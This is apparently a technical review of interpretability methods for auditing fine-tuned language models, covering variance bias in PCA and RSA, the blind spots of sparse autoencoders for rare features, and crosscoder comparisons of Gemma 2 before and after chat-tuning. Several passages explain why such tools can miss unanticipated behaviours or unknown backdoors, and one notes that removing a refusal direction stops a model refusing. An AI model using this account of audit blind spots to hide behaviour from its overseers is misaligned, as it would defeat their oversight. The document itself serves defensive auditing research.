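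If RSA can hardly distinguish a network that computes both features from one that computes only the easy one, a high similarity score between a base model and its fine-tuned version gives an auditor only weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments compared separately trained networks, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights. Direct subtraction can use that shared starting point, while RSA reduces each model to a table of distances before comparing them.

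### Whether a better method would fix this

In their 2025 perspective paper, Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that these variance differences shouldn't be called a bias, because they reflect real differences between the computations and have real effects, such as how large a push it takes to change an answer. They sympathize with this objection but reply that the inferences people draw from PCA or RSA are biased either way.

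They also doubt that a new metric would solve the problem. A metric could treat all directions equally, regardless of variance, but most directions are noise. In the small network, only two directions of the last hidden layer affect the output. Causal experiments provide stronger evidence about a given direction, but researchers usually choose which directions to test with PCA, regression or clustering, so features that those tools miss usually go untested. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the contribution of another and make the first look like the only mechanism. They suggest that this could lead to a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that give strong signals and neglects the rest.

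Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation is correct even though every intermediate result is unreadable without the key, so a system can compute systematically without readable internal features. The example is a weak guide to trained networks, though, because homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for practical use, and the researchers think practical constraints may push networks towards simpler formats.

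They recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking whether the known features account for all of it. This would work well in the small network, where the easy feature clearly doesn't explain the second output, but an auditor can't do the same for a behaviour that nobody anticipated. The two adjustments that removed the gap in the 2024 experiments, training the hard feature first and counting all 16 patterns, also require knowing the feature in advance. The 2024 paper also warns that the squared-error loss used to train sparse autoencoders may cause them to neglect low-variance features, a prediction that others have since tested.

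### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

The optimiser's effect depends on dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Without dropout, every optimiser that Lampinen and colleagues tried gave the easy feature much more variance than the hard one. With moderate dropout, plain stochastic gradient descent still did, but Adam ended with slightly more variance for the hard feature. This reversal appeared only at convergence. When accuracy on the hard feature was between 90% and 95%, the easy feature still had more variance under Adam. The researchers therefore expect large models to resemble this earlier stage, because developers rarely train them to convergence.

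Architecture and layer also matter. The researchers trained transformers with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answers one at a time. They also trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Some of these classifiers were residual networks (ResNets), which have connections that let information skip layers.

| Network and inputs | Layer | Features with the most variance |
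|---|---|---|
| Transformer, nested brackets | End of encoder | Maximum nesting depth |
| Transformer, nested brackets | End of decoder | Type of the first bracket |
| Transformer, simple English sentences | End of encoder | Sentence structure |
| Transformer, simple English sentences | End of decoder | Identity of the nouns |
| Image network without skip connections, one object | Final pooling | Colour |
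| ResNet, one object | Final pooling | Shape |
| ResNet, three objects, yes-or-no labels | Final pooling | Colour and texture, ahead of shape |

The ResNet with one object is a counterexample to the claim about learning order. Colour was the easiest feature and the network learned it first, but shape, which it learned last, soon accounted for most of the variance. The researchers suspect that skip connections create a bias towards features that require combining information from a large area, though MLPs with skip connections showed the usual bias towards easy features. In follow-up tests, switching from ten labels to two weakened the bias towards shape, and adding two irrelevant objects to the image reversed it.

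In the transformers, structural features dominated the encoder, while simple features usually explained more variance in the decoder. For the English sentences, the number of possible answers also mattered near the output. The identity of the subject noun explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, perhaps because each possible answer has its own output. Features that came earlier in the transformer's output sequence also tended to explain more variance in the decoder. Chat models such as Gemma have no separate encoder, so neither the encoder nor the decoder results are an obvious guide to what an auditor would find in them.

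### Transformers that learn one feature at a time

An appendix to the 2024 paper describes the experiment most relevant to language models. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on strings of letters and introduced the features one by one, phasing in the loss for each new feature over 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the experiment also bears on whether order matters under the optimisers that developers use in practice, which the linear theory leaves open.

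Training order affected the encoder. Once the transformer had learned the first few features, their ranking by variance changed relatively little. The researchers tentatively suggest that the early encodings were good enough for later features to reuse without much further learning, which would explain why early training had a lasting influence.

The decoder was less orderly. Each new feature disrupted the earlier ones, which then recovered, and the disruption grew as training went on. The earlier features' variance also declined towards the end of each stage, probably because of weight decay. A feature's variance often began to rise before the transformer had any training signal for it, because the decoder uses the same weights at every position in the answer. The effect of order appeared weaker near the output than in the MLPs.

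The effect of order therefore isn't limited to MLPs or plain gradient descent. But in the transformers, a feature's variance can keep changing long after the network has learned it, so a single measurement at the end of training is a poor guide to when the network learned the feature.

### Related results in other networks

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. They trained a network on 36 tasks, each requiring it to report a different class of facts about 350 animals. They then switched off combinations of the units that encode the current task and inferred which units each task depended on. Tasks the network began learning earlier relied on more units, with rank correlations of about 0.71 and 0.75 for their two measures. The simple sum of unit activations correlated less strongly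 with learning order, at about 0.57.

This study measures causal dependence directly, which R² doesn't. But Nam and colleagues observed the order rather than setting it, so the early tasks may have used more units because they were easier or more common. The correlation also weakened when they dated learning from the point where a task reached a higher accuracy, around 15% or more. Their measures seem to track how the network first allocates units to tasks more than how it later refines them.

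At a larger scale, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a standard photo dataset. They counted a feature as complex if a linear probe could read it only from the network's later layers. Simple features dominated early in training. Complex ones emerged gradually and tended to matter less to the network's decisions.

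That last finding limits how far the small experiments generalise. Lampinen and Hermann, who also worked on the ImageNet study, made the easy and hard features equally important in the MLP. In a network trained on photographs, the features that appear late may often be less important, so missing them may matter less. On the other hand, Fel and colleagues found their features by training a dictionary to reconstruct activations. If such dictionaries miss low-variance features, the most serious counterexamples could be absent from the 10,000 features they found.

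### How fine-tuning differs

Fine-tuning a language model differs from adding a second feature to an MLP in ways that could make the variance of behaviour learned late either smaller or larger. In the MLP experiments, the second stage used the same kind of inputs as the first and kept training the first feature. Training could run for up to 500,000 epochs. Fine-tuning is usually far shorter and uses different text from pretraining. A behaviour it adds may also occur on a tiny fraction of ordinary inputs, far below the 10% that counted as rare in the MLP experiments. Both differences would tend to lower the behaviour's variance over a general corpus.

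The easy and hard features in the small networks also shared no input bits, so neither could build on the other. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests, however, can use whatever it learned about harm in pretraining. The new behaviour may therefore be simple relative to what the model already computes, and simple features accounted for plenty of variance in the small networks even when they were learned second.

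In a related test, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a finished network's activations, using labels that depended equally on the easy and the hard feature. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one, so later learning favoured the feature that was already strong. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*. When networks had different early tasks but identical later training, each tended to reuse the directions along which its activations had changed during early learning.

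*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) studies small transformers in a setting closer to fine-tuning. Park trained them on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as reporting the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The transformers were never given coordinates, but they developed an internal map of the world. In one run that Park tracked in detail, the map was essentially fixed after about 15% of training, although accuracy kept improving.

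Park then fine-tuned the seven-task model on data that included 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, mixed with the original data to prevent forgetting. To see how the model represented the new cities, he trained a linear probe to read the coordinates of 4,000 existing cities and applied it to the new ones. When the fine-tuning tasks did not include distance, the new cities fitted into the existing map fairly well. When the tasks included distance, the probe's errors were nearly ten times larger. Park suggests that the new cities were represented in "hidden spaces", parts of the activation that neither PCA nor the probe reveals.

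These results concern position on a map, not variance explained, and Park describes them as correlational. As a control, he also trained with the Atlantic cities in pretraining from the start, and the probe located them as accurately as any others. The errors therefore came from adding the cities late and from the task used to add them, not from their mid-ocean location.

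## What sparse autoencoders leave out

Lampinen and colleagues predicted that the squared-error loss would lead SAEs to neglect low-variance features. Whether it does depends partly on what else the dictionary entry for such a feature could represent.

### What one more latent is worth

In an SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their values, a latent that points exactly along a feature lowers the average error by pa². For the late feature in the earlier example, with a = 1 and p = 0.01, the reduction is 0.01.

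The SAE could use the same entry to split the early feature (a = 4, p = 0.5) into two. Suppose the early feature is "this text is in French" and has two equally common variants, news and recipes, whose activations lie a distance b to either side of the feature's direction. A single latent along that direction leaves an error of b² whenever the feature occurs. Using two latents, one per variant, removes this error and so reduces the average error by 0.5b². Splitting the early feature therefore reduces the error more than representing the late one does if b is above 0.14, which is only 3.5% of the early feature's length.

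The limit on active latents favours splitting even more. A French text needs one active latent whether or not the SAE distinguishes news from recipes, but the late feature needs a second. If only one latent can be active at a time, the SAE represents only the early feature when both occur. This halves the late latent's saving to 0.005, so splitting saves more once b exceeds 0.1.

The saving is pa², so a feature's size matters more than its frequency. A feature one tenth as long as another must occur a hundred times as often to produce the same saving.

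Too tight a limit on active latents also distorts the latents that the SAE does learn, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the features exactly, including the rarest, which occurred on 5% of inputs. With an average of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features that tended to occur alongside its own. This mixing lets the active latents partly reconstruct features whose own latents can't be active. The mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. They also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

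Correlation between features causes this problem, not rarity, and it affected the latents for frequent features most. It could still affect an auditor, because a late behaviour that tends to occur alongside common features could end up as a small part of many latents and have no latent of its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents.

### A test with known features

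Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so it's hard to count what an SAE has missed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues avoided this problem by using synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data. They measured recovery by how closely each true feature's direction matched that of the nearest latent.

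They compared four kinds of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for every input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold it must exceed, and Matryoshka arranges the dictionary in a hierarchy.

In the simplest version of the test, every feature appeared in 0.625% of inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

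The failure of the other three shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong parts. A bias against rare features can't explain the failure, because all the features were equally common.

The second version tests rarity. Feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to about one in 300,000, while feature sizes followed the same distribution as before. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, and nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Rare features were no smaller than common ones when they occurred, so their lower recovery is clearly due to frequency.

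The missing features also have little effect on the score. At the chosen frequencies, the most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of all occurrences, so an SAE that recovered exactly those features would miss more than half of the list but lose only about 1% of the variance.

The features in this test occur independently, unlike real features, so the researchers repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again recovered the features best.

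### Tests against random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores for SAEs on real models would reveal this kind of failure. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In a looser version, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

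The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a known concept. Editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| Latent directions | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| At least 0.8 similarity to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
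| At least 0.95 similarity to random start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Automated interpretability ratings of the latents were also close, at 0.88 for the looser version and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. TopK's advantage on the synthetic data didn't carry over to real models, where its partly random versions were about as competitive as those of the other architectures.

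Calling the looser version "random" overstates how constrained it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that one of its latents has almost no chance of pointing closely along any given feature. But a latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction, which is a substantial amount of learning. Full training also explained significantly more variance in all 30 of their comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

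The researchers present these results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general, and the results don't show that SAEs learn nothing. They also provide no evidence about rarity or size. They matter for auditing because a dictionary with good scores may still have no latent for the behaviour in question.

### One component that dominates the score

A very large feature can distort an SAE even if it is rare. Many language models have massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token in a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these values can make the first principal component account for almost all of the variance. In Pythia-1.4B, this component holds 94% of the variance at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12, but only 11% at the last layer, layer 23. In the model's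 middle layer, only about 3% of tokens have unusually large activations. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of each text reduces the component's share from 97% to 4%.

Let w be the component's share of the variance. The total share of variance that an SAE fails to explain is

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where U₁ is the unexplained share along the component and U₂ is the unexplained share of everything else. SAEs reconstruct the component almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to zero and U₂ is approximately U/(1 − w).

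In the main experiment on Pythia-1.4B's middle layer, which used differently prepared text, the component's share of the total variance (w) was 96.2%. The SAEs left 0.86% of the total variance unexplained, but that was 22.7% of the variance outside the component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the component unexplained. A late behaviour that made up 5% of the variance outside the component in Pythia would be about 0.2% of the total, so missing it entirely would hardly change the share of total variance explained.

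On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs also used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the component, leaving almost none to represent anything else about those tokens.

One latent would be enough to represent the component, but TopK limits only the number of active latents, not their values. Two latents tilted to opposite sides of the component can reconstruct it just as well, because their sideways parts cancel. Infinitely many such combinations exist, and an SAE's random starting weights determine which one it learns. Removing one tilted latent leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled and damages the model's predictions, so each looks important. On average, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage in GPT-2 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random seed.

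Delisle and Tan fix this with a bypass. They subtract the component from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output. The table shows how many of the 50 most important latents recur across seeds in Pythia-1.4B with the bypass.

| Layer | Component's share of variance | Agreement, standard SAE | Agreement, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 68% |
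| 12 | 93% | 8% | 92% |
| 23 | 11% | 96% | 92% |

The bypass has the same effect on crosscoders. The researchers trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, including one that compared a checkpoint from partway through pretraining with the final model. The bypass raised agreement among the top 50 latents from 3–4% to 83–93%. An auditor who ranks a crosscoder's latents by importance without the bypass may therefore be looking mostly at artifacts of the random seed. However, none of the pairs included a fine-tuned model.

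The bypass does much less to recover what the SAE leaves out. It lowered the error outside the component by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models, including 1.6% in Pythia-1.4B. Agreement across the whole dictionary barely changed. Removing the dominant component mainly keeps the score from being misleading and makes the ranking stable, but much of the remaining variance is still unexplained.

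The problem is also smaller in some published SAEs than in those Delisle and Tan trained. In Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, the unexplained share outside the component is typically only a few percent higher than the total unexplained share. At one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, however, it is 56% higher.

### Rare concepts in the test data

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting concepts and steering models, tests a different effect of rarity. It measures how well methods recognise 500 concepts in passages of text, using the activations of Gemma 2 models. In one version of the test, half of the passages contain the concept. In the other, 3,600 extra negative passages lower the share to about 1%. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, with SAEs doing poorly in both versions, but the scores of PCA and a related method fell substantially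 when the concept was rare.

If a detector sometimes flags passages wrongly, a smaller share of its flags will be correct when the concept is rarer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the passages with a concept and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. About 95% of its flags are correct when half of the passages contain the concept, but only about 15% are correct when 1% of passages contain it.

The benchmark can't show whether an SAE fails to learn rare concepts, because it made concepts rare only in the test passages, not in the data used to train the SAEs, and took its concepts from existing labels for the SAEs' own latents. Much of the SAEs' weakness came from those labels. On the balanced test, the labelled latent had an average AUROC of 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using training examples to choose the best latent for each concept raised the average to 0.917. The best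 supervised method, which uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.942.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that negative results like these concern known concepts, while SAEs do well at discovering unknown ones. An auditor looking for an unanticipated behaviour has no labelled examples to give a supervised method. But an SAE can discover that behaviour only if its dictionary contains a latent for it.

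### The dictionary depends on its training data

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an Alignment Forum research post, describes a case where that latent was missing. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a collection of general text, and the other on conversations with chatbots.

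The researchers compared both SAEs with the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The chat-trained SAE had a latent that activated mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The closest latent in the Pile-trained SAE seemed to represent references to harm in general, including words like "bomb". Together, 32 latents from the Pile-trained SAE reconstructed the refusal direction less accurately than one latent from the chat-trained SAE. Removing the chat-trained latent's direction from the model also did more to stop it refusing.

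This was hard to detect from standard scores. On chat text, the Pile-trained SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat-trained one 81%. The researchers' explanation, which matches the calculation above, is that harmful instructions are so rare in general text that an entry for them isn't worth including. They trained only one SAE on each dataset, using a single small model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

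This comparison also separates rarity from training order. Both SAEs were applied to the same chat model, which had already learned to refuse, but only one had a clear refusal latent, so when the model learned the behaviour can't explain the difference. The researchers even found that an SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile.

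None of the experiments in this section varied when a network learned a feature. The synthetic features have no training history, and the massive activations show an effect of size in finished models. The experiments support the claim that single-model tools neglect rare or small features, but this affects behaviour learned late only if that behaviour is rarer or smaller. A direct test would be to train SAEs on networks like those of Lampinen and colleagues, which learned the same features in different orders, and compare which features received latents.

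### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is a larger dictionary, which can help because each further split of a common feature saves less. Suppose the early feature's activations spread evenly up to a distance of 1 on either side of its direction, instead of falling into two variants. A second latent for it then saves about 0.125, a third 0.023 and a fourth 0.008. The late feature's latent saves 0.01, so it is worth an entry once the early feature has three. In a real model, though, the SAE would have thousands of common features to split first. The refusal post cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that SAEs need larger dictionaries to capture rarer concepts.

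A larger dictionary doesn't solve all of these problems. The SAEs in the synthetic test had as many latents as there were features but still missed most of the rare features. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, doubling the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance outside the main component from 14.9% to 13.1%, but left the number of tilted latents almost unchanged. Large dictionaries also vary between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B were shared across random seeds. An auditor who trains one SAE and finds no latent for a behaviour might therefore find one with another seed.

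Changing the SAE's training data takes fewer resources. If the late feature occurred on half of the inputs instead of 1%, its latent would save 0.5 instead of 0.01. The refusal post also cites a report that adding text about bioweapons to an SAE's training data gave it more latents on that subject. But an auditor has to guess which data to add, and while it is easy to guess that an SAE for a chat model needs chat data, it is much harder to guess what would trigger an unknown backdoor.

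Whitening addresses size instead of frequency by rescaling the activations so that most directions have roughly equal variance before the SAE trains on them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the main component by 39%, slightly more than the bypass did. The reduction was under 2% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and the error rose slightly in Gemma 2 2B.

A loss could also weight errors by their effect on the model's output. In the earlier example, later layers multiply the early feature by 0.5 and the late one by 10. A latent for the early feature reduces squared error in the activations 800 times as much as a latent for the late feature does, but it reduces squared error in the output only twice as much.

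Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use the model's output to evaluate SAEs, but not to train them. They replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the model's predictions change. In Llama 3 8B, later layers passed this test more easily, partly because reconstruction errors there had less effect on the output. The test averages over ordinary text, as an output-weighted training loss normally would. Weighting by output can make up for a feature's small size, but a behaviour that never occurs in the text contributes nothing to the average.

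## Gemma 2 before and after chat-tuning

Chat-tuning changes a model's tone, format, refusals and much else at once, and nobody has a full list of the changes a comparison should find. Most of the careful work on chat-tuning uses Gemma 2 2B, because Google released both the pretrained and chat versions. That work mainly uses crosscoders.

### One dictionary, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), a team at Anthropic, introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same token, h_b from the base model and h_c from the chat model. Each latent takes a single value from the pair,

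f = max(0, e_b·h_b + e_c·h_c + k),

where e_b and e_c are the latent's encoder vectors and k is a constant. The latent then has a separate decoder direction for each model, d_b and d_c. Adding up f·d_b over all latents, plus a constant, reconstructs the base activation, and adding up f·d_c does the same for the chat activation. Training minimises

‖h_b − ĥ_b‖² + ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ f(‖d_b‖ + ‖d_c‖),

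where the sum runs over latents. The decoder directions are free to have any length, and a latent that is useless for one model should end up with a length near zero there. The relative decoder norm turns the two lengths into a score from 0 to 1:

½ [1 + (‖d_c‖ − ‖d_b‖) / max(‖d_c‖, ‖d_b‖)].

A score of 0.5 means the base and chat directions are equally long. Researchers usually call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Latents that score up to 0.1 are "base-only", and those that score from 0.4 to 0.6 are "shared".

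The penalty adds the two lengths together, which encourages latents to belong to one model. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1. Giving it a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty treated the two directions as one long vector, the length would rise only to 1.005. Adding a short base direction therefore increases a crosscoder's penalty about twenty times as much, and training tends to shrink that direction to zero.

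Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific group had 4,000 to 5,000 latents, and most of these were hard to interpret. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of 16,384 latents. About 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model.

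### Concepts that only look new

The grouping turned out to be misleading. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty (the λ term above) can make a concept seem to exist only in the chat model when both models have it.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds length 0.6 to the chat model's activation and 0.2 to the base model's, and λ is 0.5. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty shortens each reconstruction by λ/2, or 0.25. The chat model's contribution falls to 0.35, but the base model's would fall below zero, so training sets it to zero. The latent gets a perfect chat-only score even though the base model also has the concept, at a third of the strength.

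The other fault, latent decoupling, affects concepts of any strength. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent, at a penalty of f(‖d_b‖ + ‖d_c‖), or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together, at a penalty of f‖d_b‖ + f‖d_c‖. Both options have the same penalty and reconstruction, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. If the concept is also active in only one of the models on some inputs, a faithful description takes three latents. The misleading pair takes two, which favors it when the dictionary has limited space.

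Minder and colleagues tested for these faults with a method they call Latent Scaling. They took each latent's chat direction and values and found the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. When a concept is either absent or present at a fixed length, β is that length times the fraction of the latent's firings on which the model's activation contains the concept. The base model's β divided by the chat model's is therefore near 0 for a concept new to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models share.

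Computing the ratio separately for the base model's reconstruction error and its reconstruction shows which fault occurred. After complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the error, as it would in the example above, where the ratio is 0.33. After latent decoupling, the concept appears in the reconstruction because other latents represent it there. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

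Their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents and read layer 13 of 26. It labelled 3,176 latents chat-only, but 2,132 of these (67%) had a ratio above 0.6 and so were largely present in the base model. The researchers also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of those pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that chat-tuning sometimes applies an existing concept in new contexts.

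Most of the additions that the tool attributed to fine-tuning were not real. The low-variance hypothesis predicts the opposite error, that the tool would overlook what fine-tuning added.

### Counting active latents instead

The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because both count towards the limit. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder to use about 100 latents per token and repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a "false" latent is one labelled new to the fine-tuned model despite a ratio above 0.6.

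| Fine-tuned model | Labelled new, L1 | False, L1 | Labelled new, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK's labels are much more trustworthy, but the crosscoder labelled nothing as new in the medical and reasoning models, and these zeros in the last two rows are not much of a success. Both models started from models that had already been fine-tuned. The zeros are partly due to the strict cut-off, a decoder score of 0.9. By Latent Scaling, 13 latents in the medical comparison had ratios below 0.2, but none reached that score. In the reasoning comparison, no latents had ratios below 0.2 and two had ratios below 0.4.

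The count for Gemma's chat model also depends on the cut-off. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder, and 979 with ratios below 0.4, compared with 201. So BatchTopK found more genuinely chat-specific latents, even though it labelled far fewer latents chat-only.

### What the chat-specific latents respond to

Many of the 134 latents are easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, the length of answer a user wants, or questions that need information the model can't have, such as today's gold price. A latent for false information fires strongly when the user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and not at all when the user says it is in Paris. A latent for personal questions is more than three times as active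 on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?"

Steering shows that at least some of these latents affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding the harmful-instructions direction to its activations on the prompt. The model said it couldn't give instructions, citing safety. With the stereotype direction, it warned about harmful generalisations instead. In both cases it went on to talk about making cheese.

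About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These tokens also matter to the model's behaviour. When the researchers used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the outputs came at least as close to the chat model's as when they added the most chat-specific half of their candidate latents. The open-source replication found fewer chat-specific latents, and Minder and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it didn't use Gemma's own template. Its smaller dictionary is another possible reason.

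### Why they fire so often

Chat-specific latents tend to fire more often than shared ones in both kinds of crosscoder. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found about a tenfold difference in a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the frequent latents fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced this pattern to competition for places in the dictionary. Otherwise, it would count against the hypothesis, since a feature's variance rises with how often it fires, until it fires half the time. The researchers generated artificial activations for two models with 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each. A crosscoder with 1,024 latents learned exclusive latents that fired more often than the shared ones. The difference disappeared in a version with 450 features in total and 4,096 latents.

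Part of the reason is that the crosscoder is biased toward shared latents. In the notation of the earlier examples, and with a limit on active latents, representing a feature of length a that fires on a fraction p of inputs reduces the loss by 2pa² if both models have it and by pa² if only one does. A chat-specific feature of the same length must therefore fire twice as often to reduce the loss by the same amount. This factor of two doesn't explain a gap of ten by itself. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that the remaining exclusive latents must also each cover several concepts to reduce the loss enough to be learned, which would make them fire even more often.

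So the high frequencies reflect which features the crosscoder learns more than which ones chat-tuning creates. A rare chat-specific feature is likely to be missing from the dictionary altogether. The L1 crosscoder can therefore misidentify some features as chat-specific while missing others that are.

Minder and colleagues removed the preference for shared latents by selecting active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents did not increase.

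Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got better results by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and penalising those latents less. The exclusive latents then fired about as often as ordinary ones, and most were interpretable. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also describes a crosscoder with reserved shared latents, 6% of the total. It compares angles as well, to separate shared latents that kept their direction after fine-tuning from those that didn't. The relative decoder norm can't separate them because it compares only lengths.

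### How much of the behaviour the crosscoder captures

An interpretable latent may still contribute little to the difference in behavior between the two models. To measure this contribution, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the output probabilities and the chat model's own. The divergence with no latents added is the total that the latents would have to eliminate to reproduce the chat model's output.

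Using every latent, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start of each response, where the two models differ most. The two crosscoders therefore contain about the same amount of behavioural information, but they differ in how well the decoder score identifies the latents that matter. On the early tokens, the half of the BatchTopK candidates with the highest decoder scores closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. The decoder score did not identify the important latents in the L1 crosscoder, but ranking them by Latent Scaling nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

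The researchers also tried adding what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over whole responses, this error term closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did, but on the early tokens it closed less than half as much. Crosscoders therefore seem to capture how a response starts much better than how it continues.

Over whole responses, the percentages for the reconstruction and the error term add up to more than 100% because they aren't shares of a fixed total. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the target, so moving the activations halfway there would close about 75% of the KL gap, and closing 60% would take only about 37% of the distance. The difference between Gemma's base and chat models may be too large for this rule to be accurate, but the rule shows why "59% recovered" shouldn't be read as 59% of the change.

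### Training on the difference

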